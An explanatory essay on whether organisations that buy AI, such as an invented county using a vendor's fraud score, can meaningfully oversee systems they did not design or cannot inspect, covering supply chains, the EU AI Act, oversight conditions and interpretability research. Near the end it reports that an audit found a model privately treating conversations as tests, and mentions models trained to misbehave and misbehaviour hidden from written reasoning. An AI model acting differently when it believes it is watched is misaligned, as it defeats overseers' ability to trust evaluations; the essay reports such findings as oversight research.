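# Whether People Can Meaningfully Oversee Algorithms They Did Not Design or Cannot Inspect

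## Who builds, sells and uses the algorithm

Human oversight of an algorithm means that people watch a computer system that makes or guides decisions and can step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals rely on oversight for software that analyses scans, employers for software that ranks applicants, and governments for software that picks out benefit claims to investigate. The people overseeing a system rarely built it. Governments buy most of their AI from private companies, according to *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) found that five of the seven US cities it studied had no capacity to build AI themselves. Officials in such cities have to oversee systems that other people designed and that they often cannot inspect. How far they can do this depends first on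 what the systems consist of and who holds each part.

### Rules and learned models

An algorithm is a set of steps for turning an input into a result. A person can write the steps by hand. For example, a welfare office might flag every household that declares less than half the income an employer reported. A clerk can read that rule, apply it on paper and see where it will give the wrong result, such as for someone who lost a job in March.

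A learned model comes about differently. Its developers start from a large amount of data, and a computer program works out from the data a procedure for predicting some outcome; this is roughly how the US Congress's audit office describes machine learning in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The data that the program learns from are the training data. For a fraud score they would be past cases, each with some facts about the household and a label recording what investigators concluded. The weights are the numbers by which the model gets from the facts to a result. In one of the simplest kinds of model the result is

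s = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where each x is a fact about the household (income, number of children, changes of address), each w is the weight on that fact, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training begins with arbitrary weights. The program computes s for a past case, compares it with the label (1 if investigators confirmed fraud, 0 if they did not), shifts each weight a little in the direction that narrows the gap, and moves on to the next case, many thousands of times over. Nobody decides that a change of address should count for 0.3. That number comes out of the data.

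The algorithm produces a score, such as 0.87, without giving a reason. If it had only a dozen weights, a statistician could read them and see what drives the score. The large language models behind chatbots have billions of weights in many layers, with each layer working on the results of the one before, and no single weight corresponds to anything a clerk would recognise.

Developers check a trained model on a testing set, a portion of the data reserved for this purpose. GAO says the testing set should be large enough for statistically relevant results and representative of the data as a whole. A good test result therefore shows how well the model performs on cases like those in the developer's data. The result also depends on the labels. If every household without a fraud finding is labeled honest in the vendor's data, the label is wrong for any household whose fraud nobody investigated.

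### One county's purchase

Suppose a county pays food and housing benefits to 40,000 households and employs six investigators. To help choose which files to open, it buys a fraud score from a company, the vendor. The vendor trained its own model on closed cases from other counties. But much of a benefits file is free text, such as caseworkers' notes and letters from landlords, and the vendor's model can only take in numbers. So the vendor sends the text to a language model that another company, the upstream developer, runs on its own servers. The language model returns a few ratings, such as how consistent the household's account of its employment is. The vendor's model combines these with the income and household figures to produce a score from 0 to 100.

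The county is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Its investigators open a file when the score passes 80. The head of the fraud unit is the overseer and may override the system by leaving a file shut despite a high score or opening a file despite a low one.

The county is invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits, in which one organisation develops a language model and a second adapts it using records from two unrelated hospitals. Researchers call this kind of arrangement a supply chain. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, define one organisation as upstream of another if it provides something that the other's AI work materially depends on. Starting from 36 large model providers, they searched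 more than 13,000 public documents for such links and found a network of about 9,700 organisations. Their map is densest around those providers and leaves out private deals, so it shows the top of the chain better than the end where counties buy.

Each party to the county's purchase sees a different part of the system.

| | Language model's training data and weights | Vendor's training cases and weights | Test results | Live decisions |
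|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | Yes | No | Its own tests of the language model | Only the text that passes through its servers |
| Vendor | No | Yes | Its own tests of the score, and whatever the upstream developer publishes | The scores, but not what investigators found unless the county reports it |
| County | No | No | Whatever the vendor passes on | The scores, the overrides and what investigators found |

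The vendor has black-box access to the language model, meaning it can give the model inputs and see the outputs but cannot see inside it. The county has the same kind of access to the vendor's score, if the contract lets it submit test cases. The county cannot inspect the score, which would mean examining the code, weights, training data or development records. This problem is usually called opacity, a term that covers vendor secrecy, the buyer's lack of skill, and models too complex for anyone to follow.

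Unlike either company, the county finds out what investigators discovered when they opened a file, though it learns nothing comparable about unopened files.

No row of the table is complete, which is typical. Neumann and Singh (2026) write in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that a party to such a chain can generally see and control only the components it manages, and that typically nobody can observe all the components and how they interact. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what a party can see along the chain its "accountability horizon".

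The horizon matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the county's scores start to run high for households with foreign surnames. The vendor steers the language model with written instructions, and the upstream developer may have put its own instructions ahead of them. As *Position is Power* (2025) points out, each organisation can see only the instructions it added. Neither can therefore tell whether the bias comes from its own instructions, the other's, or the two together. The cause might also be an update. Hopkins and colleagues observe that a change to an upstream model can break the products built on it or make them behave unexpectedly, and that the downstream company may be unable to reverse the effect. The county's scores could therefore shift even if neither the vendor nor the county had changed anything.

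Someone may also know of a fault but not tell others. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes knowledge of risks as confined to individual suppliers, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. It adds that some risks arise only from the combination of several suppliers' technologies and do not appear until the system is in use.

The county may not even know that the upstream developer exists. DataGrail, a company that sells privacy software, reviewed the data-protection documents of 2,400 business software providers that advertise AI features. LaCasse reported in *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts* that 63.6% of the vendors failed to disclose processing by another AI provider. DataGrail stands to gain from an alarming figure, but its chief executive attributed the omissions to companies now adding features faster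 than their lawyers can revise the documents.

### What the buyer receives

Vendor due diligence is the set of checks that a buyer makes on a vendor and its product. Most of these checks happen before the purchase, and most rely on the vendor's own answers.

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of the seven cities about how their cities buy algorithms. In a full competition, the city publishes a request for proposals and vendors reply in writing. In one city, about ten evaluators then scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project team's qualifications, and invited the top three vendors to give a live demonstration. Cities had to sign a contract before they could use a system that the vendor kept behind a paywall, and three of the employees regretted terms they had negotiated before the harm came to light. Cities make many purchases without a competition, because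 the tool is cheap or free or because they join a contract that another government has already negotiated. The sample leans towards large cities, and smaller governments probably have fewer specialists.

At the end of such a process the county might hold five things.

Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed thousands of state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah in *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). They classed 77% of the provisions as standard boilerplate, while 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These counts are a rough measure, since one well-drafted clause giving the buyer a right to audit could matter more than many others. Contracts can also limit the help a buyer gets. One city in the study by Johnson and colleagues had trouble reaching its vendor, then found that it was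 entitled to five support calls.

The county will probably have a security certificate as well. A certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used international standard, shows that an outside auditor examined how the vendor manages information security, including who can log in, how the company protects stored data and what it does after a break-in. This is useful when the files contain people's incomes and addresses. The audit does not cover whether the score is accurate, whether the training cases resemble the county's residents, or whether errors fall more heavily on some households than others, so a vendor could pass it with a model that picked households at random. The cities' own technology reviews had much the same gap. Johnson and colleagues found that reviewers commonly looked at security, ease of use and compatibility with existing software, but did not usually ask whether the system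 worked, because with ordinary software people assume that the programmers got it right.

The third item is a model card, a short standard document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), now requires federal agencies that buy a language model to request a model card, or a similar card for the whole system or for the data. They must also request the acceptable use policy, materials for users and a channel for complaints. The memorandum serves an executive order on political neutrality in AI and does not bind counties, but it is a fair guide to what a large buyer thinks it can get. OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to hand over sensitive technical data such as weights. It also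 warns that more information is generally available from sources close to the original developer than from a reseller or an integrator. Our county is two steps away from that developer, so if a card reaches it, the card may well describe the original language model and contain nothing about fraud.

The vendor's answers to a questionnaire come fourth. A coalition of US state and local governments, for example, wrote a 23-question fact sheet for vendors to complete.

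Agencies sometimes test the AI they buy, and federal guidance encourages them to do so both before and after they award a contract. GAO found that the way an agency makes the purchase can prevent this. One team at the Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to save time, and then could not require the vendor to do any testing after the award. Agencies also need people who can design the tests, but officials at all five agencies that GAO examined reported too little access to data scientists and other technical experts. A team at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled even to write the criteria for choosing between vendors.

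### The sceptical argument

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Brauneis and Goodman sent open-records requests to 42 US agencies to test the limits of transparency around government algorithms. According to a summary by Kuehnert and colleagues, the agencies consistently lacked access to basic information about their own systems, such as what data the developers had trained them on or which facts about a person went into a decision. Staff may have known more than the requests revealed, since a records request covers only what an agency has on file. But the requests were also made before general language models added another company to many of the supply chains for these systems.

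A more recent statement of the doubt is *No One to Blame* (2026), which holds that people assessing an opaque system have no means of confirming how it really behaves, and that this makes it far harder to oversee the system while it runs. Applied to an organisation that buys its AI, the doubt becomes an argument in five steps:

1. Meaningful oversight requires being able to tell, often enough, when the system is wrong.
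2. Telling this requires knowing how the system was made or how it works.
3. A buyer knows neither at first hand.
4. The vendor's disclosures do not fill the gap.
5. So the buyer cannot meaningfully oversee the system.

The first premise relies on the idea that oversight is meaningful when someone can notice the system's errors and change the result, and does so often enough to matter. The head of the fraud unit has the authority to override any score, but according to the premise, that authority is worth little to someone who cannot tell which scores to override.

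When a file comes up with a score of 87, nobody yet knows whether the household committed fraud, so the overseer has no right answer to check the score against. Knowing where the score came from could help. If the head of the unit knew that the vendor's training cases came from counties where poor families rarely move, they would have reason to doubt a high score for a family with three addresses in a year.

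Premise 3 describes the ordinary position of a buyer. The county did not help choose the training cases and has never held the weights. The premise is limited to knowledge "at first hand" because people learn a great deal from others who were present, and the vendor's staff could in principle tell the county everything relevant. According to premise 4, they do not do so in a form the county can use. A sceptic may mean that the documents leave things out, that they are too vague to act on, or that the county cannot check them.

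The conclusion follows from the four premises, so anyone who thinks the county can oversee its fraud score has to reject at least one of them. The same argument applies to the vendor, because it bought its language model from another developer and knows mostly what that developer chooses to publish about it.

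## What makes oversight meaningful

The sceptic's first premise is that meaningful oversight requires being able to tell, often enough, when the system is wrong. Whether that is true depends on what oversight involves beyond watching a system and being able to step in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a job that an organisation deliberately gives people to reduce the harm from using the system.

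Oversight, which in the county is the job of the head of the fraud unit, is easy to confuse with due diligence, audit and accountability. Vendor due diligence mostly ends when the county signs the contract, before the score has affected any household there. Audits are carried out from time to time by outsiders, who may discover that the score has been too harsh on single parents for a year, but by then investigators have opened the files. Accountability also comes afterwards. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard definition of it, an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. The head of the unit may have to explain a wrongful investigation to the county board even if nobody could have prevented it, so a county can have accountability without oversight.

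People can oversee a system without checking each file. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish live monitoring from periodic review, in which someone reads the logs and changes how the system handles later cases, and from limits that people set in advance and revise as they learn how the system behaves. If the head of the unit studies a month's results and raises the threshold from 80 to 85, the head is overseeing the system, although the change comes too late for that month's files. This differs from an audit because the head remains responsible for correcting the system.

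Baum and Laux also distinguish overseeing a process from being a step in it. If no file can open without a signature, the person who signs is a "gate". An overseer is a "switch", someone who can redirect a system that runs without them. One person can be both, but someone who clicks "approve" on every file without thinking is only a gate.

Several people can share the work of oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects single outputs. In the systemic layer, people watch for patterns over weeks and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, someone enforces the law and the contract. A county that buys its score from a vendor can staff most of this itself, but only the vendor can retrain the model.

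### The four conditions

Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and propose four conditions a person must meet to do that reliably.

*Causal power* means that the overseer can act to change the system or its effects. With a factory robot, this might mean pressing a stop button. With software that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the supplier. If the stop button is broken, or the workplace ignores the overseer's objections by default, the overseer has only "pseudo-options".

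Overseers have *epistemic access* when they know enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how to intervene and what effect that would have. According to Sterz and colleagues, they may be unsure or even ignorant about some things, as long as they know enough to achieve their aims.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can decide on an action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Finally, overseers need *fitting intentions*, which means they have to want to reduce the risk. A racist overseeing a university admissions system could use ample power, knowledge and self-control to disadvantage applicants of colour.

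On this account, power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If an employer appoints an overseer who lacks one of them, it therefore cannot fairly blame that person. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, since this varies with the setting, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree.

### The AI Act and the EDPS

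Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include some AI used in hiring, credit scoring, medicine and public administration. The Act uses "provider" to mean the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, which in the county's case is the vendor. Paragraph 4, quoted in full in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets overseers do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

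The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, each with an example. Many of them correspond to a missing condition for meaningful oversight.

| Condition | Abilities in Article 14(4) | Mistaken assumption | Example from the EDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
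| Causal power | (d) to disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the system; (e) to stop the system safely | Overseers have the authority and the tools to override | Polish job-centre advisers, some of whose managers discouraged or forbade overrides |
| Epistemic access | (a) to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for problems; (c) to interpret its output correctly | Overseers know what to do | Basque judges and police, who reportedly often lacked the training to interpret a risk score for partner violence |
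| Self-control | (b) to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system (automation bias) | Overseers are able to do the task | An Uber safety driver who was watching television when the self-driving car killed a pedestrian |
| Fitting intentions | No direct equivalent | Overseers have fitting intentions | Australian welfare staff whose targets rewarded issuing many debt notices |

The match is inexact in places. Sterz and colleagues, who made their own comparison of their conditions with the Act, link awareness of automation bias to knowledge as well as self-control. They attribute the empty cell to the law's focus on actions rather than motives. The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, shows what that focus can miss. Between 2016 and 2019 it compared tax records with the income that welfare claimants had reported, and often issued a debt notice when the two differed. Staff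 were formally responsible for checking the notices, and the EDPS believes that in theory they had the power and understanding to override them. But many staff processed notices without a proper review because management wanted volume. The same failure could happen even if overseers had all five abilities in Article 14(4).

Sterz and colleagues also point out that Article 14(4) covers the system's output but not its input. The head of the fraud unit might interpret a score of 87 correctly without knowing that half the income figures behind it were a year old. The list also mixes concrete items, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as a proper understanding of the system's limitations. *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that overseers need "the necessary competence, training and authority". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that for AI agents, which carry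 out long series of actions on their own, the whole list presupposes a kind of control that is hard to establish in practice.

The EDPS also notes that buyers may assume a system will face only the conditions its designers planned for, or that it will hand unusual cases to a human. They may also expect oversight to make up for a poor product, although flawed algorithms often produce subtle errors that even well-trained people miss. The EDPS chose its examples to illustrate failure, so they do not show how often oversight succeeds.

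### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers came to the problem through autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions for a system to be under meaningful human control.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Their example is a program that classifies photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but does so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. The program would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. A fraud score likewise tracks fraud only if it would have been low had the household been honest. A score that rises whenever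 a family moves house fails this condition, even if it is accurate in a county where honest families seldom move.

A system can also follow its instructions closely and still miss their purpose. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes reasons close to an action, such as the intention to send a particular draft, from more distant ones, and notes that a system can track the close reasons perfectly while failing on the distant ones. The county wants to find overpayments so that the money reaches families who need it. A score could be good at finding overpayments but frighten those families out of applying, and nobody checking files one at a time would notice.

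The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may hold them responsible for what the system does. They do not have to be the user. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot ought to check the aircraft before flying or have someone inspect it, which inevitably means relying on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. The designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

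This allows buyers to control a machine that somebody else built, but the same person must both understand the machine and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody satisfies the tracing condition. The same could easily happen with a purchase. The vendor's engineers know that the score is unreliable for self-employed people but regard each investigation as the county's decision, while the head of the fraud unit accepts responsibility for the investigations but has never heard of this problem.

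### Hard cases

Suppose the head of the unit can block any score but has no means of judging one. Of 100 files with high scores, 20 belong to honest households. If the head tosses a coin to decide whether to block each score, about 10 honest households avoid an investigation, about 40 cases of fraud go unexamined, and about one in five of the remaining files still belongs to an honest household. The overrides reduce the number of investigations without making them more accurate. The head could still stop the system if every household scored 100, so the power to block scores helps against a breakdown that anyone would notice, but not against ordinary errors.

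Advisers in Polish job centres had the opposite problem. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers met the job seekers and had formal authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and some local managers prohibited changes. Someone who recognises a mistake but cannot correct it can still contribute to oversight if their reports reliably reach somebody who acts on them, which is how Gaube and colleagues expect the layers to work together. Lack of authority may also affect how people see their own position. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one.

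A harder case is a reviewer who always agrees with a system that is always right. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. Nobody can improve decisions that are always right, so by this definition the reviewer's oversight is not meaningful, however carefully they work. Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness by what the overseer has and can do, and the reviewer meets that definition. Baum and Laux agree with them, arguing that much of effective oversight consists of watching and deliberately not intervening, which makes no difference to a correct output but means that a defective one would have been stopped.

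I think most people would agree that someone can oversee a system without overriding it when it makes no errors, just as a lifeguard is still guarding on a day when nobody gets into trouble. So the requirement that an overseer changes the result "often enough to matter" has to refer to the share of errors they would catch rather than the number of overrides, which makes agreement rates hard to interpret. The EDPS reports an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Their oversight was perfect if the 5% they rejected were exactly the wrong recommendations, but useless if they rejected 5% at random. When a system is nearly always right, even a capable reviewer may become less effective over time, because people who go a long time without seeing an error tend to stop looking, which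 psychologists call learned carelessness.

Time pressure weakens oversight mainly by limiting what the reviewer can learn about each case. Suppose that 2,000 scores a year pass the threshold and the head has thirty seconds for each, or about 17 hours in all. In thirty seconds, the head can notice that a file belongs to a different person with the same name, but can't read the caseworker's notes and find out why the family moved. The EDPS similarly observes that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. The head's oversight is therefore meaningful only for errors that are visible at a glance.

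The same 17 hours would let the head spend twenty minutes on each of 50 files. That could reveal a pattern that quick checks would miss, which the county could then correct for everyone. But the EDPS warns that sample reviews usually happen after the decisions have taken effect, and that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed.

### Knowing how a system works and knowing when to rely on it

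Knowledge is the condition a buyer is most likely to lack, and there are two kinds. The first is knowing how the fraud score works, which means being able to explain how the model gets from the facts about a household to a score of 87. The second is knowing when to rely on the score, or for which households and in what circumstances it tends to be right.

A person can know how a score is calculated without knowing how well it predicts fraud, or the reverse. A statistician at the vendor could know every weight but not how the score performs in this county. The head of the unit might know from two years of results that investigators confirm fraud in 60 of every 100 high-scoring files, but in only 15 of every 100 high-scoring files where the family has moved three times in a year. The head would then have a strong reason to doubt a score of 87 for such a family, even without knowing the weights.

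Premise 1 requires only the second kind of knowledge, because to tell when the system is wrong, an overseer has to know where it can be trusted. The accounts above have much the same requirement. Article 14(4)(a) refers to "relevant capacities and limitations", which Sterz and colleagues take not to include every detail of the system, and the tracing condition refers to capabilities and effects.

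Gaube and colleagues list the kinds of evidence that can alert an overseer, and the county could collect several of them itself:

- a change in the distribution of outputs, such as twice as many high scores in May as in April
- a violation of the rules of the field, such as a high score based on wages from a job that the file shows has ended
- a disagreement between the score and a valid outside benchmark, such as what investigators found.

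Their list also includes valid confidence estimates and signs that people are using the system in conditions different from those it was trained in. The county would probably need the vendor's help with both.

Even a complete description of a system's rules would not show whether its decisions are good. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, quoted by the EDPS, argued in 1983 that a human operator cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions are "acceptable". She was writing about industrial automation, and concluded that the operator had "an impossible task". That conclusion is too strong for a fraud unit, where a reviewer can spend an afternoon on a doubtful file, but it is a fair warning for anyone who supervises a fast system live.

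*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It adapts tracing to scientific research and holds that the condition fails if one cannot understand how the system's behaviour unfolds. That is reasonable for scientists, whose purpose is to understand things, but a county could avoid investigating honest families without such an understanding. The EDPS worries that overseers in areas such as credit scoring often have no natural baseline for judging a decision, and it sees clear advantages there in models simple enough for people to follow.

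This worry applies to the county. Its results cover only the files that investigators opened and the groups that someone thought to compare, and they may stop being reliable when the vendor updates the model. The classifier of wolves and huskies would have made no errors until the first husky in the snow, but someone who knew that it was detecting snow could have predicted the failure. Knowing how a system works is therefore one way to find out when to rely on it. According to premise 2, it is the only way, or at least a necessary one, which is a much stronger claim than premise 1.

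### Why compliance is hard to test

When a law requires meaningful oversight, somebody has to check whether an organisation has it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods ranging from checklists to experiments. A checklist might ask whether the overseer has had training, whether they have been warned about automation bias and whether there is a stop button.

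Recent proposals include many questions of this kind. One check in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) is whether a human operator can take control of the system at any time. The checklist for recruitment software in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) covers whether overseers have received documentation or training on how the system works. These are sensible questions, but a "yes" is less informative than a "no". The Polish advisers, for example, would have passed a check on whether they had formal authority to override.

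The alternative is to measure what overseers do. A tester gives them outputs, some of which the tester knows to be wrong, and counts two things. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct outputs that they override. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, combines the two in a standard measure of sensitivity:

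d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. Someone who decides by coin toss has an expected d′ of 0. Suppose the test contains 20 wrong scores and 80 correct ones. The head of the unit overrides 12 of the wrong scores and 8 of the correct ones, which gives H = 0.6, F = 0.1 and a d′ of about 1.5. A deputy overrides 18 of the wrong scores and 40 of the correct ones, for a d′ of about 1.3. The deputy catches more errors because he or she objects more readily, but is slightly worse at telling wrong scores from correct ones.

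How readily an overseer should object depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If one score in 100 is wrong and both kinds of mistake matter equally, the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* implies that the overseer should override only on evidence at least 99 times as likely to appear with a wrong score as with a correct one. If missing a wrong score is ten times as bad as overriding a correct one, the threshold falls to about ten. The county has to decide how bad it is to investigate an honest family compared with missing a fraud before anyone can grade the head of the unit, though using a checklist lets it avoid that decision.

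Langer and colleagues list several reasons why regulators may still prefer checklists. Experiments are expensive and require people who know how to run them. The results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and it is unclear whether an organisation should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. Some risks have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. Yet without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation can always argue in hindsight that its own was the best possible.

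Airports have a partial solution to this problem. Their X-ray scanners can insert images of fictional weapons into scans of real luggage at unpredictable intervals, and the screener learns at once whether they caught or missed each one. The EDPS recommends this technique to keep overseers alert, and it also produces a hit rate. The county could do something similar by attaching false scores to closed files, where it knows what investigators found, and mixing them in with the week's work. This would measure how well the head of the unit catches errors, but only the kinds the county already knows how to imitate.

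## Not designing a system and not being able to inspect it

According to premise 2 of the sceptical argument, nobody can tell when a system is wrong without knowing how its makers built it or how it works. This covers two separate gaps in a buyer's knowledge. The buyer did not design the system, so it did not see the design choices being made. It usually cannot inspect the system, so it cannot examine what those choices produced. The two gaps often occur together, but four combinations are possible.

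| | Designed it? | Can inspect it? | What they still do not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician who built a score with twelve weights | Yes | Yes | How well the score will do on new cases |
| Developer of a large language model | Yes | Yes, but can explain only parts of what is there | Why the model gives most of its answers |
| County that downloads an open-weight model | No | The weights, but seldom the training data or development records | What the developer trained the model on, tried and abandoned |
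| County that buys a score as a service | No | No | Everything except the inputs, the outputs and what the vendor passes on |

Suppose the county's own statistician had built a small model from old case files to score households for fraud. The statistician would know that investigators in some years recorded only large frauds, so many small ones are labeled "honest". They could also look up the model's weight on a change of address and calculate by hand how one more move would change any household's score.

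The developer of a large language model has the same kind of records, but mostly designs the procedure by which the model learns. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin contrasts this with traditional engineering, where experts can trace an accident to something like a sheared bolt. When a neural network fails, even its developers often don't know why.

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. A county that runs one of these models on its own computers can test it as often as it likes, and nobody can update it without the county's knowledge. But the weights don't come with a record of how the developer trained the model. If the developer had removed most of the Spanish documents before training, the county would learn this only by testing the model on Spanish letters or from the developer.

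A county that buys its score as a service has neither the weights nor the history, and the fraud-score vendor lacks both for the language model it uses.

### Secrecy, skill and complexity

In 2016, Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished opacity caused by secrecy, by lack of skill and by complexity. Each cause has a different remedy.

Some systems would be understandable if their owners disclosed them. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, infers from its documentation that people could understand the model if the company did not keep it secret. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, points out that even a simple decision tree can be a black box to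 outsiders. Under EU law, a company can protect information as a trade secret as long as it is secret, is commercially valuable because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. Other laws can still require the company to show the information to public authorities. Söderlund argues that the AI Act does so, giving oversight bodies access under a duty of confidentiality. A regulator may therefore see information that the vendor's customers cannot.

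The remedy for a lack of skill is training or recruitment. A short course could teach the head of the fraud unit what a weight is, and hiring a statistician could help much more, but neither would help if the vendor keeps the model secret.

Complexity is harder to remove, because even an inspector with access and skill can learn from a large model only what the available tools can extract. Burrell recommended combining audits, more transparent alternatives and public education, and suggested simplifying models by removing inputs that don't affect the result. Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that people still need a reason to believe a higher-level account of a complex model.

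### What designers can read from a large model

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a model from its internal workings. The home page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes this research, states that "nobody really knows" how large language models work internally. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it the "interpretability gap". It also says it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures that ordinary behavioural tests miss.

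Researchers mostly study activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. In one approach, circuit tracing, they build a simpler stand-in for the model and draw a graph of the concepts that lead from a question to an answer. According to *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026), the Anthropic researchers who described the method obtained interpretable graphs for only about 35% of prompts. The graphs also omit attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words affect the next one, and contain large unexplained parts that researchers call "dark matter".

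A newer method produces descriptions in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, V, turns an activation h into a written description. The second, R, has to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training adjusts both copies to make the difference between

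h and R(V(h))

as small as possible. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction tends to be worse, so the descriptions become more informative as training goes on. But nothing in the procedure directly rewards a description for being true or even readable, which is why the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

They used the tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some conversations, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test, although its written output did not mention one. They also gave the tool to AI agents trying to find out what was wrong with a model deliberately trained to misbehave. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without the model's training data. So access to the weights can sometimes make up for not having been involved in the training,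 at least when there is a planted fault to find.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions of the tool for popular open-weight models. A county that had downloaded one of those models could therefore use some of the designer's own tools, if it employed someone who knew how. Black-box access would not allow this, because it doesn't include the model's activations.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic now put less emphasis on explaining models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main long-term goal had been to understand a model's mechanisms fully. The team now concentrates more on catching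 misbehaviour that does not show in a model's written reasoning and on tracing the causes of particular incidents, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

A designer today can therefore investigate a particular question about a large model, such as whether it treated a conversation as a test, look up the training data, and repeat parts of the training with a change. These abilities give the designer an advantage over a buyer. But if the head of the fraud unit asked why the language model had rated one family's account of its employment as inconsistent, the upstream developer could probably offer some evidence but not a complete explanation. If premise 2 required a complete explanation, nobody could oversee a large language model, including its developer.

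### Drugs that nobody could explain

In 2019, the philosopher Alex London argued against demanding that medical AI be explainable, because doctors have long relied on treatments they do not fully understand. We expect experts to explain the causes behind their advice, as a structural engineer can explain why an arch will bear a load. London considers this reasonable in engineering, where most of the relevant causes are known, but not in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century although it remains uncertain why it works.

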